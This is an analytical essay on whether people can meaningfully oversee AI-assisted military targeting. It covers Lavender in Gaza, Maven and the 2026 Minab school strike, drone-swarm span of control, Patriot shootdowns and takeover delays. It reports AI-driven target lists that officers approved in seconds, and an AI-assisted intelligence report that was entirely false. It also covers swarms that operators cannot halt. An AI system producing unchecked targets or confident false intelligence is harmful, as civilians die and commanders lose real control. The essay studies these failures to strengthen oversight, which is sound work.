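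One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have made the approver say no. Someone who looks only at the screen can reject a target that is visibly wrong, such as a bus labelled as a missile launcher. But if the file lists a school as a warehouse, and everything else in the file fits a warehouse, the approver needs another source to notice the mistake. In laboratory tests, people also tend to over-trust software, so approvers can miss even visible mistakes.

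Some of The Cove's other proposals would do more to formalize approval than to improve the review of the target. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each item. This could stop a tired commander from overlooking a low score, but it adds no new information. Another would require a second person to approve riskier strikes. The second person will probably miss whatever the first missed if both read the same summary. Requiring the second person to find the building in a recent photograph would make the approval a review, because that person would be checking the target against separate evidence.

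A commander doesn't have to repeat the analysts' work, and couldn't for hundreds of targets. Signing quickly is reasonable if someone else has checked carefully. The danger is that each person assumes someone else has checked, as Swan did over Baghdad when he thought a controller on the ground could see the house.

### Lavender

The best-known account of people approving targets without reviewing them is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It draws on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza and had direct experience of using AI to generate targets.

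According to these officers, Lavender marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. It scored people from 1 to 100, according to a summary of the account in Fortune (2024). In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to find out why the software had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

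One officer told Abraham that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, only to check that the person was male. The officers knew that about 10 percent of the people marked were errors, and that some had only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. The army usually attacked the people marked at home at night, with their families present. A separate automated system called "Where's Daddy?" tracked the targets so that the army could strike once they were home.

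At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking their sex would catch very few of these errors. If a tenth of those people were women, for example, the check would remove 370 of them and leave 3,330 men. These totals only illustrate the scale, because the software marked 37,000 people but the army did not necessarily approve or attack them all.

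The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* describes the army's criteria for a correct identification as lax. With a stricter definition of a militant, the rate would be higher than 10 percent.

The time limit was partly a choice by the officers' superiors. Officers quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* said that before October 7, 2023, several people discussed an individual target and a legal adviser signed off on it. After the Hamas attack, their superiors constantly pressed them for more targets. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." Another preferred the software's judgment to that of grieving colleagues, because everyone there had lost people in the attack.

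On this account, the most important human decision came before any of the 20-second checks, when someone senior let officers rely on the list. The law requires an attacker to verify each target, and nobody can do that by approving a list of thousands of people in advance, even if they thought hard about whether a 10 percent error rate was acceptable.

### The Israeli army's denial

The army rejected much of this account in a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information on members of armed groups up to date, and said it is not a list of people confirmed as eligible for attack.

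The army also said that, besides the analysts' independent check, staff must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and commanders judge proportionality from the information they have before the strike. The procedure it described has no separate step for a legal adviser, though lawyers may still have taken part. The army said that most of the munitions it used were precision-guided, and it denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. A few days later its spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, again defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyze information before operations, according to UPI (2024).

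Some of the disagreement is about wording, since a database that combines sources and ranks people by how likely they are to be militants could fit both descriptions. But the officers and the army contradict each other on whether the system ranked people and whether officers treated the result as a list of people to attack.

The army and the officers could both be telling the truth about the checks, since the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, compares the two accounts and asks what checking followed the software's initial review. The army could have answered by saying how long its analysts spent on a target or how many they rejected, but its statement gives neither figure.

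The officers' account deserves considerable weight because they had direct experience and described their own conduct unfavorably. But they were few and anonymous, and may have come from unusually hurried units. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the army's systems, but concludes that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza, including Lavender, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If that is right, even an analyst with plenty of time would have needed information from other sources.

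### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Maven, a Palantir-built system that was running Anthropic's Claude at the time, helped generate and prioritize targets, according to Summers. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes the strikes as a coordinated barrage that Maven made possible.

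If one person had approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, they would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten people sharing the work could have spent about 14 minutes on each.

Nobody measured either figure, and both assume that all the approval took place on the day of the strikes. In practice, staff prepare target lists partly in advance. The slower pace after the first day is consistent with this. The military said it had struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks, which works out to about 385 a day after the first day. The number of approvers is not public, and a commander may have approved groups of targets together as part of a plan. The average would also hide large differences between targets, since a well-known air base needs less thought than a single building in a town.

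Preparation can give people far more than 86 seconds, but the longer a target stays on a list, the more likely the place is to have changed, so someone has to check it again shortly before the strike. If each check took an hour, 1,000 targets would need 1,000 hours. A cell of 20 people, like the one that matched the 2003 targeting cell in exercises with Maven, would need 50 hours to do this. The 2,000 people behind the 2003 cell could in principle have done it in half an hour, although many had other jobs. A force that uses software to cut its targeting staff may therefore have too few people left to recheck a long list before a war.

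### The school in Minab

On the first day, US forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Teachers had heard that the war had started, and at about 11:00 they began closing the school and calling parents to collect their children.

The strikes began at about 11:22. According to the research group Forensic Architecture, there were nine in a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building hit. Weapons experts identified the missile in a video of the attack as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in the war.

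Published death tolls differ because they come from different dates and sometimes count different people. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a toll of at least 175 on March 11, when officials were still identifying bodies. In April the Minab prosecutor gave a final toll of 156: 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic worker and an unborn child. Reports of about 120 deaths count only the children.

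The number 168 became a symbol of the attack in Iran, and the national soccer team wore it on pins as the number of victims. Anadolu Agency's *CNN* (2026) gives it as the number of children killed. That does not fit the prosecutor's breakdown, and the figure is probably an earlier total for all victims. The toll of 156 is the best available because it comes with details of who the victims were. It comes from Iranian officials, but they lowered the earlier figures, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely.

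### Why the strike was approved

A preliminary military inquiry found that outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency had probably led to the strike, The New York Times reported in March. The school building had once been part of the military compound. Satellite images show a wall separating it from the rest of the compound by October 2016 and a soccer field there by August 2017. The school also had a website. Two people familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that US intelligence had labeled the building a factory or an arms depot.

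Anadolu Agency relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that senior commanders disregarded notes in the target database showing that some of the intelligence on Iran was old. Intelligence and military officials had also exchanged messages about reviewing targets that relied on years-old information. If this is accurate, the people in charge had the information they needed to ask for another check. It is still unclear whether the person who approved this target could see the warnings.

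In September, officials described the strike to Bloomberg as a "cascade of preventable failures." They cited gaps in the intelligence about the site, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. They also said President Trump had asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

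Palantir could be right in a narrow sense. If an analyst entered the building as a military site before 2016 and nobody corrected the record, the original mistake was human, and the same error could have ended up on a paper list. But software that lets a small staff handle 1,000 targets in a day makes it easier to act on old records without anyone opening them. The public evidence does not show how much this contributed at Minab.

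US forces may also have had a chance to correct the mistake that day. Iranian media began reporting the attack on the school at 1:47 p.m., and more strikes followed at about 2:30. Forensic Architecture argues that US forces could have reassessed the target in between. That would have required someone who was following the news from Minab and had the authority to halt strikes that commanders had already approved.

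### What has changed since

Palantir has upgraded Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating relays. This directly addresses the reported cause. A program can easily compare a file's date with that of the newest satellite image, and it will check every target equally thoroughly, however many there are.

The upgrade's value depends on what happens when the software finds a problem. Commanders reportedly ignored the earlier notes and could ignore a new warning too. A stronger design would block the strike request until a named person had looked at a recent image and recorded what it showed.

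Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. They were concerned that targeting could outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab case supports this concern only in part. The intelligence had been out of date for years before the war, so the military had time to authenticate the target but failed to do so. The rush in the last days of February then removed a late chance to catch the mistake.

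The Pentagon opened its investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On July 13, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime and said US forces had been reckless about the risk of hitting a civilian building. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

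Until it does, no one can say which of the conditions of judgment failed for the person who approved the strike. That person may have had no time to read the file, may have read it without seeing a warning, or may have seen one and thought that refusing would make no difference.

### Fewer people to object

The US military launched its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan in 2022 to catch mistakes of this kind and ended it in 2025, as Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. The plan called for deeper study before an attack, including up-to-date maps of where civilians were. An inspector general's report later found that the military no longer had the people, tools or infrastructure to comply with two federal laws on civilian casualties.

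Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. People who worked on a program tend to believe in it, and nobody can prove that the program's staff would have found the school. But the soccer field was visible from above. A targeting analyst looks mainly for military buildings, while an analyst whose only job was to look for civilians near a military compound would have had a good chance of noticing the field.

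The administration also lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force and widened the categories of permitted targets, according to the national security personnel Allam interviewed. In 2003, a strike that threatened more than thirty civilians reportedly needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Lowering the level of authority speeds up approval because fewer people have to review each strike. The remaining approver may know the local situation better than a defense secretary would, but is more junior and so less able to resist pressure for more targets.

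In February 2025 Hegseth moved to replace the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks. That September the Pentagon authorized up to 600 military lawyers to serve temporarily as immigration judges. It is unclear whether this left fewer lawyers to advise on targets in Iran. Even if it did not, lawyers who saw their superiors lose their posts may hesitate to object to a strike.

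### Could software give approvers more time?

Supporters of these systems argue that software can do the slow work of searching and sorting, leaving people more time to judge. They also point out that people made terrible targeting mistakes without AI, including at al-Mansur.

The argument about time is sound but incomplete. Suppose a team has ten hours, and each target takes 50 minutes to prepare and 10 minutes to check. The team can handle ten targets. If software cuts the preparation to five minutes, a commander can choose to have the team spend 55 minutes checking each of the same ten targets, or keep the check at ten minutes and handle 40 targets.

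In Gaza the army seems to have used much of the saved time to attack more targets. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, or roughly 320 a day, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The army said that Gospel, another of its AI systems, helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. It gave no data to support this, and critics called the system unproven at best.

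A fair test would compare the software's error rate with that of people working without it on the same targets. The 10 percent figure for Lavender has no such comparison. Even if software makes fewer mistakes per target, it can make more in total because it proposes more targets. For example, analysts who pick 100 targets and get 20 percent wrong make 20 mistakes, while software that proposes 10,000 and gets 10 percent wrong makes 1,000.

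Software may also make weak intelligence look stronger. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source of the data.

Keating cites a recent example reported by CNN. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst's report was entirely false. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources believed that the incident had "almost started a war." It is not public how the analyst used the AI or how the error was discovered, so the case doesn't show whether a formal review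 worked or somebody happened to notice.

Summers accepts that Western militaries cannot keep their current form of oversight while targeting at machine speed. He wants governments to agree now on which judgments must remain human, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up strikes. For example, software could search for reasons not to attack a proposed target and show them to the commander, who could weigh them against the recommendation. The search would need sources other than those behind the original proposal.

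It would also help to know how often approvers reject proposed targets, though a rate near zero could mean either that the proposals are excellent or that nobody is reading them. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine and counting how many the screeners catch. A targeting staff could test approvers the same way in exercises, using files that wrongly describe a school as an arms depot.

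## People who supervise many machines

Unlike an approver, who can set a file aside to think about it, a supervisor has to keep track of drones that are still flying, and the one that most needs attention may not be on the screen. A person's span of control is the number of machines they can supervise without neglecting any.

Most military drones still need at least one person each, and often several. A pilot and a sensor operator fly each American Reaper, while others launch it, repair it and study its video. Armed forces want each person to supervise many drones instead, because crews take a long time to train and, in Ukraine, the enemy hunts them. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of the drone company Shield AI, described the goal in iHLS's *Robotic Battlefield* as moving from 50 soldiers supporting one drone to one person supporting 50.

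Supervisors assign areas and tasks, watch for anything the machines can't handle, and stop actions they disagree with. They rarely steer the machines themselves. In one US trial, a commander could pick a building and order a search of its walls. Software then chose nearby drones with suitable cameras and replaced any whose batteries ran low. Julie Adams, who led the study of that trial, compared the commander to a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments, according to Oregon State University.

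A human on the loop usually works by what engineers call management by exception, in which the machine acts unless someone objects. The power to object is weaker than the power to approve, because the strike goes ahead if the operator is too busy or confused to stop it.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study people and robots use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can run effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from how long a robot can be left alone and how much effort it takes to direct. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, express both quantities as times:

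Number of machines = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Suppose a drone can fly for 120 seconds without help and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the operator can attend to six other drones for 20 seconds each, so one operator can supervise seven drones in total.

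This assumes that the operator notices every problem immediately and never has to finish one task before starting another. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone waits 20 seconds before the operator gets to it, every interaction effectively takes 40 seconds. Dividing 120 by 40 and adding one gives four drones.

Even without waiting, seven drones would keep the operator busy 100 percent of the time. Studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that performance gets much worse once people are busy more than 70 percent of the time. In a 140-second cycle, that limit leaves 98 seconds for interactions, enough for four drones.

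Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with a simulated attack on enemy air defenses. Each operator supervised four drones flying planned routes to their targets and changed the plans when threats appeared. Including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent. Most of the waiting occurred because operators did not realize that a drone needed attention. Even under management by exception, which should have removed most of the other delays, waiting reduced predicted capacity by 36 percent. Because every operator supervised four drones, the experiment estimated capacity rather than measuring how many drones a person could manage.

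Other experiments suggest that one person can supervise only a fairly small number of robots when each needs individual attention. An early study of simulated search robots found little benefit beyond about eight per person, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). In *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) modeled a supervisor for whom each added vehicle brings a smaller gain, until adding another makes the whole group accomplish less.

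### What the formula leaves out

The formula works with averages, but several emergencies can happen at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often single laboratory robots needed human help and estimated that ten of them would take up 9 to 31 percent of one operator's time. It cautions that such averages do not bound the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times. The laboratory robots could pause until someone came, but a drone under fire usually can't.

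Suppose each of seven drones has a 5 percent chance of needing help in any 20-second period. If their problems are independent, two or more will need help at once in about 4 percent of periods, or about eight times an hour. But in combat the problems are often related. A jammer that cuts off one drone may cut off all seven, when the operator most needs to know what the drones are doing.

Some decisions also take much longer than others. Rerouting a drone around a hill may take 20 seconds, but deciding whether a man in a doorway is a fighter could take three minutes. By then the other six drones would have passed their 120 seconds of neglect time. A conscientious supervisor would have to choose between neglecting them and hurrying the decision about the man. Setting the span of control by the average interaction time makes this conflict more likely, because the hardest moral decisions are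 rare and barely affect the average.

The formula also depends on how designers measure performance. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that is quickly getting closer to its goal but heading into a dead end. It is doing well if designers judge it by its speed. A drone flying smoothly toward a bus that its software has labeled a truck would also seem to need no attention. Designers can increase neglect time by making drones better at flying alone, without making them better at telling a bus from a truck.

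The number of machines can also change during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to report its color and rate their workload. When the swarm grew by eight or more drones between clips, accuracy fell. When it shrank by two, participants' reported workload tended to stay the same or rise. The participants were not trained operators, and software could easily have flagged a missing drone. Still, the drop in accuracy is a reason to be careful about handing one supervisor all of a colleague's drones during a fight. Hunt and colleagues also consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical, because a suitable limit depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves.

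### Ukraine's swarms

Ukrainian forces have used software from the company Swarmer to let groups of drones coordinate their own attacks. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Cherevko (2025) in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, the operator sets a search area and tells the drones to attack once they find the target. One drone scouts and plots a route, and the others decide when to drop their bombs.

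The software reduces the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. An officer whose unit had used it more than 100 times said operations typically involved three drones. Other units had launched up to eight together, and tests had used up to 25.

Three people controlling three drones is still one person per drone. With eight drones, there are nearly three per person, and the ratio exceeded eight per person only in the tests. Wild Pines' *Operators Become Supervisors* (2026), a blog post by a former military robot engineer, says the system put three people in control of 8 to 25 drones over more than 82,000 missions. That treats the largest combat launch and the largest test as the ends of a normal range. The mission total also does not show how many drones flew in each mission.

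Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, has claimed that much larger swarms are now possible, with up to 690 drones, in an interview summarized by Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*. That figure refers to how many drones the software can coordinate, not how many a crew has supervised in battle. Kupriienko also said that this kind of cooperation between drones was not yet widespread.

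Kupriienko said that an operator can intervene if something goes wrong with a single drone, but that intervention becomes impossible with a swarm. If he means that nobody can call off the attack, the person watching has no veto, and the swarm does not qualify as an operator-supervised weapon under the US definition. It would also be hard to reconcile with the supervision that the Senate's draft requires. If he means only that nobody can correct individual drones, an operator might still be able to recall the whole swarm while the radio link lasts.

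Kupriienko compares a swarm's task to a "kill box," an area in which a commander has authorized attacks. Whoever assigns the task must make sure there are no civilians there, as with rocket artillery. The comparison is fair about who is responsible. But rockets land within minutes, while drones may search for longer, so a family could walk into the area after the commander has checked it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study mainly of disaster response, warns that swarm operators may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt or object. A Swarmer operator who saw the family but could not stop the drones would be in that position.

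The Institute for the Study of War reports that a Russian defense industry source described a simpler method to the state news agency TASS. The source said Russian forces had combat-tested software that lets one pilot control several first-person-view drones by switching between them while the others cruise. This is very close to what the fan-out formula describes, and it works only while no two drones need steering at once. The source gave no results that outsiders could check.

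### DARPA's swarm trials

The best measurements of one person supervising a large swarm come from OFFSET, a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its manager, Timothy Chung, said in the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* that he wanted a single operator working alongside a swarm commander, rather than 100 to 250 troops walking around with joysticks and their heads down.

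Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the final exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a room with no view of the swarm. On the main days of data collection, the team fielded 81 to 93 real air and ground vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. The missions included finding and securing a high-value target.

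The study's answer to the question in its title is yes. An algorithm used data from sensors on each commander's body to estimate overall workload every few seconds, and it classified 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload. If each estimate covered five seconds, the overload totaled about 33 minutes out of 17 hours. The commanders still completed their missions.

The overload figure is less reliable than it appears because some of the data behind it weren't measured. The commander's headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from an existing model for visual workload. Watching the display was a large part of the job, and an average cannot show when there was too much to see. The noise meter also malfunctioned during every shift, and the researchers replaced the bad readings with simulated ones.

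Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped build the system over four years. An infantry officer with a few weeks' training might do much worse. The two commanders worked together on the shift that flew the largest swarm, with 140 real vehicles, and the team recorded no workload data for that shift. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that passed on orders, so the operation used far more than one person per hundred vehicles.

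The trial also removed most of the difficulty of choosing targets. Printed tags represented fighters, civilians and bombs, and each drone identified what it had found by looking up the tag's number. No tag was ambiguous the way a man holding a shovel at dusk is. The trial is good evidence that one expert can send many vehicles around a town and keep a mission going, but it provides almost no evidence about whether that person could judge dozens of possible attacks.

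When people supervise a swarm as a whole, each decision, good or bad, affects more machines. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team changed the rule for where its drones landed. The team wrote the new rule, tested it in simulation within two hours and used it the same day with more than seventy aircraft. A mistake in a rule about targets could reach as many aircraft just as quickly.

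### Pilots who direct uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that would fly with crewed fighters and carry sensors or missiles. In 2023 its planners assumed two for each fighter. That is few compared with OFFSET, but the supervisor would also be flying a jet and might be under attack.

The fan-out formula can account for the time a pilot spends flying. If each uncrewed aircraft again runs alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, a full-time supervisor has a 140-second cycle to divide among them. A pilot who spends half of that cycle flying has 70 seconds left, enough for three aircraft. In a dogfight, the pilot could have no time to supervise for minutes, so the uncrewed jets would need safe instructions to follow when the pilot stops responding.

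Early demonstrations used fewer aircraft. General Atomics, which makes one of the new jets, announced that an F-22 pilot had directed one of its MQ-20 drones over Nevada in October 2025, using a tablet in the cockpit. In December 2025 Boeing's MQ-28 shot down a target drone over Australia while working with a crewed fighter and a radar plane. These flights showed that the radio links and controls worked. To learn how many aircraft a pilot can supervise, testers would have to add more drones, give the pilot an enemy to fight and count the pilot's mistakes.

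### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews supervised a radar that tracked many aircraft and missiles at once and software that classified each one by features such as speed, height and path. In semi-automatic mode the crew decided whether to fire, but in automatic mode they could only stop the system from firing.

Early on March 23, a British Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an identification signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They believed a missile was coming at them and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

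A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software's criteria for recognizing these missiles covered weapons from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. It also found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked much of the wider air picture. Their training had focused on recognizing generic threats and reacting quickly, and did little to prepare them for false alarms.

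Before the next shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 over central Iraq, after the system classified a track as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who helped write the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders had kept the launchers on standby to prevent another accident. When the track appeared, the crew got an order to make the launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. On this account, nobody ordered a shot, and the people involved didn't realize that taking the launchers off standby meant giving up their veto over firing.

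Both crews had the authority to hold fire, and doing so would have saved the aircraft. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked information, because their only signs of a missile came from the battery's own equipment and their check got no reply. They also had little time or relevant training. Doubt gave them little reason to wait, because the missile might have killed them if they had held fire and been wrong.

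So many friendly aircraft were flying that mistakes were likely even with good software. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. If each sortie passed through the view of ten units, and the software misclassified one pass in 200,000, there would still be about two false alarms. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly planes, so 18 percent of its targets were friendly.

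### After the shootdowns

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot operated too automatically for a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, changes to software, displays and training, better identification equipment, and better data sharing between air defense units. The Army has since developed a command system called IBCS that combines data from many radars, so a Patriot crew can check a track against a sensor other than its own, which the crew that shot down the Tornado could not do.

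Training improved less, according to John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that crews still practiced too many routine drills and spent too little time on ambiguous situations. He thought that supervising an automated system well takes a great deal of expertise, but that armies tend to assume automation lets them train people less.

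A similar accident happened at sea in December 2024. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had been defending against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea, mistook an American F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier for an incoming missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. Another missile narrowly missed a second jet. The Navy's investigation found problems with identification and data sharing, as well as poor decisions by people aboard. The crew, not an automatic system, chose to fire, but most of the conditions from 2003 were present: friendly planes coming home, a recent attack, faulty identification and very little time.

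Supervisors of defenses against drones can have more time. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 185 kilometers an hour takes about 195 seconds to cover 10 kilometers. A jet-powered one at 500 kilometers an hour takes 72 seconds, close to what the Tornado crew had. If thirty of the slower drones arrive together, one supervisor has 6.5 seconds for each. The supervisor can let the system fire at everything in the sector or risk letting some drones through.

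Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turret has shot down an attack drone without human input, according to Wild Pines. Automatic fire does little harm if the only friendly thing in the way is a cheap drone. Small drones often carry no identification equipment, and both sides use similar models, so automatic guns are likely to shoot down some friendly ones. People are in danger when a helicopter or crewed jet crosses the same sector. The Tornado and White's F/A-18, both crewed jets, would have counted as equipment under the US exemptions from senior review.

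## People who take over when a machine fails

A fallback operator leaves a task to a machine in normal conditions and takes over when the machine can't continue. Airline pilots do this when an autopilot disconnects, and so do drivers of partly automated cars. Armed forces also rely on people to back up their machines. In Ukraine, however, drones often take over from their pilots, because jamming cuts off the pilot while the drone is still working.

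### How a takeover works

In a takeover, something has to detect the fault and alert the operator, who then has to understand the situation, take control and act. These steps don't always happen in that order. For example, people can take the controls before they know what is wrong.

On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. About a second later, a co-pilot said he had the controls. He raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but French investigators concluded that the crew never understood the aircraft was stalling. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

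Most measurements of takeovers come from research on automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers of real cars from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Most people respond quickly but a few take much longer, so a system designed around the average will not give the slowest people enough time.

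A driver can respond quickly without understanding the road. Experimenters often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, and drivers given that long still show poor awareness of their surroundings. Liang and colleagues compared the time researchers recommended with the time drivers took. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds and needed another 6 seconds as a buffer. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that drivers of partly automated cars often step in without any request from the car, so they have to notice the problem themselves.

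A weapon operator probably needs more time to take over than a driver does, because the operator must work out who is at the target as well as where the machine is going. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute and still made the wrong decision.

### Skills that fade

Later research supports Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of dozens of studies of people who had stopped practicing a task. After more than a year, average performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations, which would put a typical person at about the 8th percentile of the original group. Physical skills faded less than mental ones.

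Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2014, when they tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and fly by hand, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognizing failed instruments.

If the same is true of drone operators, those who have relied on automation for months may still steer well but fail to notice that the camera is showing the wrong village. Testing only their steering would miss the problem. They would need to practice finding their position and identifying targets without the software.

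### In Ukraine the machine is the backup

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that a drone and its pilot use. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 meters. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as a drone descends. A pilot is therefore most likely to lose the link in the last seconds of an attack.

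If a drone loses its link to the pilot, terminal guidance can finish the attack on the target the pilot chose. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex described a 20-kilometer strike on what looked like a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said.

The technology has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, a tiny fraction of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Trench Art, a military newsletter, reports that AI targeting became widespread on small FPV drones in 2025 and on medium-range drones in 2026. In September 2026 a defense source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, a medium-range drone, in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

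Before handing over control, the pilot decides whether the object on the screen is a military target, whether anyone else is too close, whether the target is worth a drone and when to lock on. After that, the pilot can make small corrections only if the link still works. The software does not check the target again. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the software on Russia's Molniya drone follows a moving shape that stands out from the background without identifying it. If the truck the pilot locked on to turns out to be an ambulance, the drone keeps following it.

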